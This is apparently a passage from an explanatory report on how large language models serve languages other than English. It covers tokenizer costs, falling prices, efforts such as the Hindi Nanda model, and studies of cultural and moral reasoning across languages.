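Outside India and Africa, Serval counted tokens in 124 translations of the same news articles. Depending on the tokenizer, the median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as the English. Khmer needed 2.43 times as many with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 14.32 times as many with Mistral's. Chinese needed 5% fewer tokens than English with DeepSeek's tokenizer, so English is not always the cheapest. The only figures for Anthropic's recent Claude models are for French (1.45 times as many tokens as English) and Chinese (1.15 times). Claude also used about 84,000 tokens for the English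 articles, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000, so the price per token is a poor way to compare companies. None of these studies covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

A high token count does not necessarily mean worse answers. Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy. The model scored 59% in Amharic and only 37% in Wolof, which needs far fewer tokens. A moderate relationship could go undetected in a sample of 15 languages, but the result suggests that a better tokenizer alone would not close the gap in quality.

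### Do falling prices solve the problem?

The cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

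If prices fell at that rate in every language, the extra cost would amount to a delay. A task in Bengali, which costs 1.56 times as much as in English, would fall to today's English price in about two months. A task in Odia, at five times the English price, would take seven or eight months. This is a good reason to doubt that token prices alone will keep individual users away from AI for long.

The ratio still matters to anyone with a fixed budget. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a customer service chatbot using GPT-4o for 100,000 conversations a month would cost about $600 in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia (converted from rupees). If prices fell 13-fold, the English bill would be $46 and the Odia bill $231. The difference would shrink from $2,400 to $185, but the same money would still pay for only a fifth as many conversations in Odia as in English.

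Changing models can save more than changing languages. On the same assumptions, the Odia chatbot would cost about $54 a month with Sarvam's 105B model, far less than the English one with GPT-4o. The estimate does not address whether the answers would be as good.

The 13-fold figure may not apply equally to all languages. Roodman and Bye used tests of mathematics, science and games, and did not compare languages. Much of the saving comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that matches an older one, and a small model that matches it in English may not match it in Yoruba. But the cost of a given level of quality could also fall faster in Yoruba than in English, because Anthropic's small models have improved so much in Yoruba.

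Working windows have also grown. GPT-4o's window holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens hold in English, about 20 times what ChatGPT could hold in English in 2023. But long tasks can make the price gap wider than the token ratio. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a task in which a program resends the whole conversation at every turn. The French version, with a token ratio of 1.41, passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29, and the English version did so at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one.

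A provider could charge by the character instead, as Google did in a trial version of its PaLM 2 service in 2023. That would change who pays, but the model would still process the extra tokens. To reduce their number, the developer needs a new tokenizer and then has to retrain at least the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

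## What did Choudhury want changed, for languages and for cultures?

Choudhury told MBZUAI that developers should devote a certain percentage of their effort to languages their models handle badly, instead of further improving the models in languages they already handle well. He did not name a figure, but he expected this to bring a greater return. Models have more room to improve in such languages, and Anthropic's small model has gained far more in Yoruba than in Spanish. A company that measures its return in money may still prefer English, where a small improvement reaches far more paying customers.

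Choudhury said that people learn the languages and join the cultures that offer them a better living, so without a deliberate effort to support many languages, the world will become more uniform and lose knowledge. This concerned him more than commercial reasons did. Joshi and colleagues made a similar prediction in 2020, warning that a lack of technology could draw speakers of the least-resourced languages towards the best-resourced ones. Neither source offers evidence that this is happening. Schooling and migration to cities were drawing people away from small languages long before LLMs existed. AI could also slow the process, since someone with a good translator has less need to learn a dominant language.

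### Are two to three thousand languages within reach?

Choudhury did not expect LLMs to handle all of the world's roughly 6,000 languages equally well. But he thought developers could aim to support two to three thousand with the data available, and called it "a question of our collective will".

His own earlier work suggests that a lack of data is an obstacle as well as a lack of will. In the 2020 count, only 294 languages were above class 0, the class with almost no data. To reach 2,000, developers would have to add at least 1,700 languages from class 0 or from outside the count. Joshi and colleagues called bringing class 0 languages into the digital world "probably impossible", because models would have virtually no plain text to learn from. They thought that even class 1 languages would need an organised movement to collect labelled data.

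Researchers have since collected some web text in many more languages. DCAD-2000 covers enough languages to fall within Choudhury's range, but only a small share of those are classed as high- or medium-resource. Whether his target is realistic therefore depends on what "support" means, which he did not define.

For translation, the target no longer looks unrealistic. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents machine translation for 1,600 languages, more than five times the number above class 0 in 2020. Omnilingual ASR, a speech recognition system from 2025, covers a similar number. Translation into English can also help a chatbot work in other languages, as it helped GPT-4 in Burmese, but the answers still depend on what people have written in English.

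### Ways to cover more languages

The most obvious way to cover more languages is to train one large model on all of them, so that languages with little text benefit from what the model learns from the others. But Ramesh, Sitaram and Choudhury (2023) note in *Fairness in Language Models Beyond English* that adding languages helps the low-resource ones only up to a point, after which performance starts to fall.

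Balancing the training data does not guarantee success either. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025), BLOOM and XGLM, whose developers balanced the languages, did worse than later models with fewer parameters that learned mostly from English. The later models also had much more training text, so the comparison does not show that balancing did harm. By 2026 the best commercial models had come close to parity in languages as different as Maltese and Yoruba, which makes the single large model the most successful approach so far in the languages researchers have tested.

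Regional models, such as SEA-LION for Southeast Asia, cover fewer languages, which may help. Ramesh and colleagues cite evidence that models perform better when the languages they cover are geographically and culturally close.

Other teams concentrate on one language, and Choudhury has joined one of them. MBZUAI names him as co-lead of Nanda, a project that built two open-weight models for Hindi and English. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted Meta's Llama models instead of starting from scratch. The team added Hindi tokens to Llama's vocabulary, which enlarged it by about a fifth and halved the number of tokens per Hindi word. They then inserted new layers and trained these on 65 billion tokens of text, leaving the original layers to preserve the model's English. The text included Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin letters, and the mixture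 of Hindi and English that many people use online. The team then trained the models to follow instructions and respond safely in both languages.

The larger Nanda model, with 87 billion parameters, did better than open-weight models of similar size at summarising, translating and following instructions in Hindi. Its lead was smaller on multiple-choice tests, according to MBZUAI's *Building an AI model that actually speaks Hindi* (2026). Both Nanda models scored highest among models of their size on tests of the background knowledge Hindi speakers have about subjects such as farming, law and traditional medicine. The comparison does not include the leading commercial models, which already perform almost as well in Hindi as in English. Nanda's main advantage over them is that anyone can download and modify it.

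Few other languages have enough text for the same method. Zamir and colleagues set the upper limit for a low-resource language at 2 billion words, a small fraction of the 65 billion tokens. Even in Hindi, the team lacked a truly large collection of authentic text. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which presents a compact Hindi model called LilMoo, also gives scarcity of data as the main reason few researchers have worked on Hindi alone.

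A cheaper option is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. *Kakugo* (2026) applies it to low-resource languages. Distillation can make a language cheaper to serve, but only if the large model can already handle that language. For most class 0 languages, someone would have to record speakers or collect texts before any of these methods could work well. Meeting Choudhury's target therefore depends as much on paying for fieldwork as on training models.

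### Knowing a language without knowing its customs

A model can write a language perfectly and still misunderstand the people who speak it. In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (2023), Rao, Khandelwal, Choudhury and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of Rajesh, a meat-eater in an Indian village. He can rent a house near his work, in a vegetarian neighbourhood, only if he hides that he eats meat. The researchers told the model that Rajesh put compassion for his neighbours' beliefs above justice. GPT-4 still advised him to take the house, because he could go on eating meat there "while also respecting the cultural beliefs of his neighbors". But his neighbours object to anyone eating meat at home among them. The test was in English, so weak language skills do not explain the mistake.

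Hindi pronouns are a smaller example: the language has several words for "you", and the choice depends on age, rank and intimacy. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey Choudhury co-wrote, cites a finding that ChatGPT had learned only a simplified version of these conventions. The survey compares this to what anthropologists call a "thin" description of a culture, which records what people do but not how they understand it. It warns that much of the online text about poorly documented cultures is likely to be thin, because outsiders write it. More text would not necessarily solve that problem.

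Ramesh and colleagues argue that writing a bias test for each culture cannot work as a general solution. Researchers usually test for bias with collections of sentences about particular groups, to see whether a model favours stereotypes. Their survey lists seven such datasets that go beyond English. Together they cover 12 languages, but not Hindi, and four of the seven deal only with gender.

Translating these datasets would not fill the gap, because prejudices are often local. Caste matters in both India and Nepal, for example, but the castes and their names differ between the two countries. Prejudices also change over time and combine with one another, so the number of possible tests has no clear limit. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that researchers need ways of measuring and reducing bias that do not require a new dataset for every case.

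This is a good argument against waiting for complete coverage, but not against making more datasets. SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes that researchers produced with the help of language models, covers 178 countries. A test that leaves out most cultures can still expose a serious fault in a model.

### Putting the values in the prompt

In a talk in January 2024, Choudhury argued for models that can reason across moral values and cultural conventions, according to the summary in *LLMs for Everybody* (2024), from the Indian Institute of Science. Rao and colleagues had made the case for this approach a few months earlier. They think developers should not train an LLM to hold a particular set of values, because people in many societies will use it and no single ranking of values suits them all. The datasets for such training also over-represent some values. For example, one draws mostly on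 the social norms of the United States. A rule that is sensible in one product can also ruin another, since a model that ends every rude conversation would be useless for dealing with angry customers.

They propose that the company deploying the model, or the user, should state the values in the prompt. They call this statement an ethical policy. It ranks moral principles by priority, though it may leave some unranked. It can be as general as "loyalty over objective impartiality" or refer to a particular friend and a particular professional rule. The model should then decide the case according to the policy or, if the policy does not settle it, reply that it cannot decide.

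To test this, they took a well-known dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, and wrote three more. In one of these, Monica has done most of the work on a research paper, but her friend Aisha, who fell ill during the project, needs to be its first author to get into a PhD programme. The researchers wrote 18 policies for each dilemma. Half the policies reversed the priorities of the other half, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. They put each of the 72 combinations of dilemma and policy to the models six times, changing the order of the possible answers. GPT-4 chose the answer in the researchers' key 93% of the time and ChatGPT 68%. GPT-3 chose it 53% of the time, little better than guessing between yes and no.

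Rao and colleagues overstate the result when they call GPT-4 a nearly perfect ethical reasoner. Five people who tried the same 72 cases agreed with the answer key in only 45 to 51 of them. GPT-4 may have reasoned better than they did, or it may have interpreted vague principles in the same way as the people who wrote the key. "Can't decide" was never the right answer, so the test did not measure whether a model recognises when a policy is too vague.

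The results offer little support for the claim that training a model to hold values makes it a worse reasoner. Rao and colleagues suggest this as a reason for ChatGPT's low score. But text-davinci-003, one of the older models they tested, was also trained with human feedback, the usual method for teaching values, and it scored higher than a related model that was not.

### The same dilemmas in seven languages

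Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, repeated the experiment with machine translations of the dilemmas and policies, which they checked by translating them back into English. These are the percentages of answers that matched the key:

| Language of the prompt | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 78.0% |
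| Spanish | 88.4% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 87.2% | 70.4% |
| Arabic | 79.4% | 47.3% |
| Swahili | 71.5% | 41.2% |
| Chinese | 69.9% | 60.6% |
| Hindi | 62.7% | 50.7% |

These scores are a problem for Choudhury's proposal, which is meant to let people outside the West specify their own values. In 2024 the models followed instructions about values least reliably in languages such as Hindi and Swahili. A shortage of data cannot fully explain this, because GPT-4 did slightly worse in Chinese than in Swahili. Agarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned different values along with each language or just understood some languages less well.

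Much the same team used a psychological test in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The model reads a dilemma and ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. Its score rises when it gives more weight to abstract principles such as justice than to self-interest or social rules. ChatGPT scored 48.1 in English and 25.6 in Hindi.

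Critics of the theory behind this test object that it rates moral principles above loyalty to a community, which is a cultural preference. A low score might then reflect different values rather than poor reasoning. Poor understanding is more likely in this case, because ChatGPT's score in Hindi was no better than picking the considerations at random.

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are now old, and models have improved greatly in Hindi. Some differences between languages persisted into 2025, when *One Model, Many Morals* compared how models explained their moral decisions. Explanations in Hindi were shorter than those in English and Chinese and contained fewer signs of moral values. The study measured those signs with a dictionary developed from English texts, which may account for part of the difference.

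### Is language a good guide to culture?

All these experiments vary the language of the prompt, but language is a poor proxy for culture. Spanish is an official language in about 20 countries, and a farmer and a software engineer who both speak Hindi may disagree about many things. Many people also write to chatbots in English, so a model that inferred values from the language of the prompt might treat a user in Lagos like one in London.

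Khandelwal and colleagues' results illustrate the difficulty. They speculate that answers in well-resourced languages reflect the values of the societies that speak them. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 2 fit this idea. Their judgements in Russian differed most from those in English, and an international survey found the same pattern in the values of the societies. But ChatGPT's judgements in Russian and English were quite similar. The survey also places Russia and China close together, yet all three models' judgements in Russian and Chinese differed considerably.

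Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in LLMs and found that 35 used language to represent culture and 37 used region. None of the papers explicitly defined culture, and most of the datasets were in English. They ask researchers to state which aspect of culture they are measuring, such as food or kinship, and to study how people in a particular place use an application.

Choudhury's more recent work moves away from testing models' knowledge of particular cultures. In *Meta-Cultural Competence*, Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue that culture has too many subdivisions for such testing to succeed. Any combination of region, religion, age or profession can have its own customs, and almost everyone belongs to some group that a model has little information about. The three researchers want a model to recognise that customs vary, notice unfamiliar ones, and ask the user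 about them.

They tried to measure the first of these abilities in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. If someone asks which side of the road people drive on, the model should be uncertain, because about a third of countries drive on the left. If the question mentions Kenya, the uncertainty should disappear. The researchers calculated uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model puts all the probability on one answer and highest when all answers are equally likely:

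*H* = −Σ *p*(*d*) log *p*(*d*),

where *p*(*d*) is the probability the model gives to answer *d*. They then subtracted the entropy with a country named from the entropy without one. A positive result means that naming the country made the model more certain.

They asked 25 questions about everyday customs, first without naming a country and then naming each of five countries. Naming the country increased the model's certainty in only 48% of questions for India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. On average, the model became less certain when the question named Iran. With so few questions and such varied results, the average change for the other four countries was not clearly different from zero. The model answered 44% of the questions about Iran correctly, against 36% for the United States, so knowing facts about a country and recognising how customs vary appear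 to be separate abilities. The experiment did not test whether a model can ask useful questions, which matters more to users.

### When local values conflict with universal ones

A model that adapts to its users' values may help them do harm. Ramesh and colleagues mention cultures that discourage pregnant or breastfeeding women from eating nutritious food. A health chatbot that respected this taboo could endanger mother and child. Rajesh's case is less clear-cut, because a ban on meat-eaters respects the neighbours' beliefs but in India can also keep out Muslims and people from lower castes. A prompt that ranks the community's customs first would instruct the model to overlook that exclusion.

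Rao and colleagues concede that a model with no values of its own could cause harm, and they would accept training on a small set of broad values that "the community" collectively accepts. They do not name these values or explain whose agreement would count. Earlier in 2023, Choudhury, Ramesh and Sitaram had gone further, writing that multilingual models need shared value systems that take diverse cultures into account, though they acknowledged that such systems might still overlook some cultural differences.
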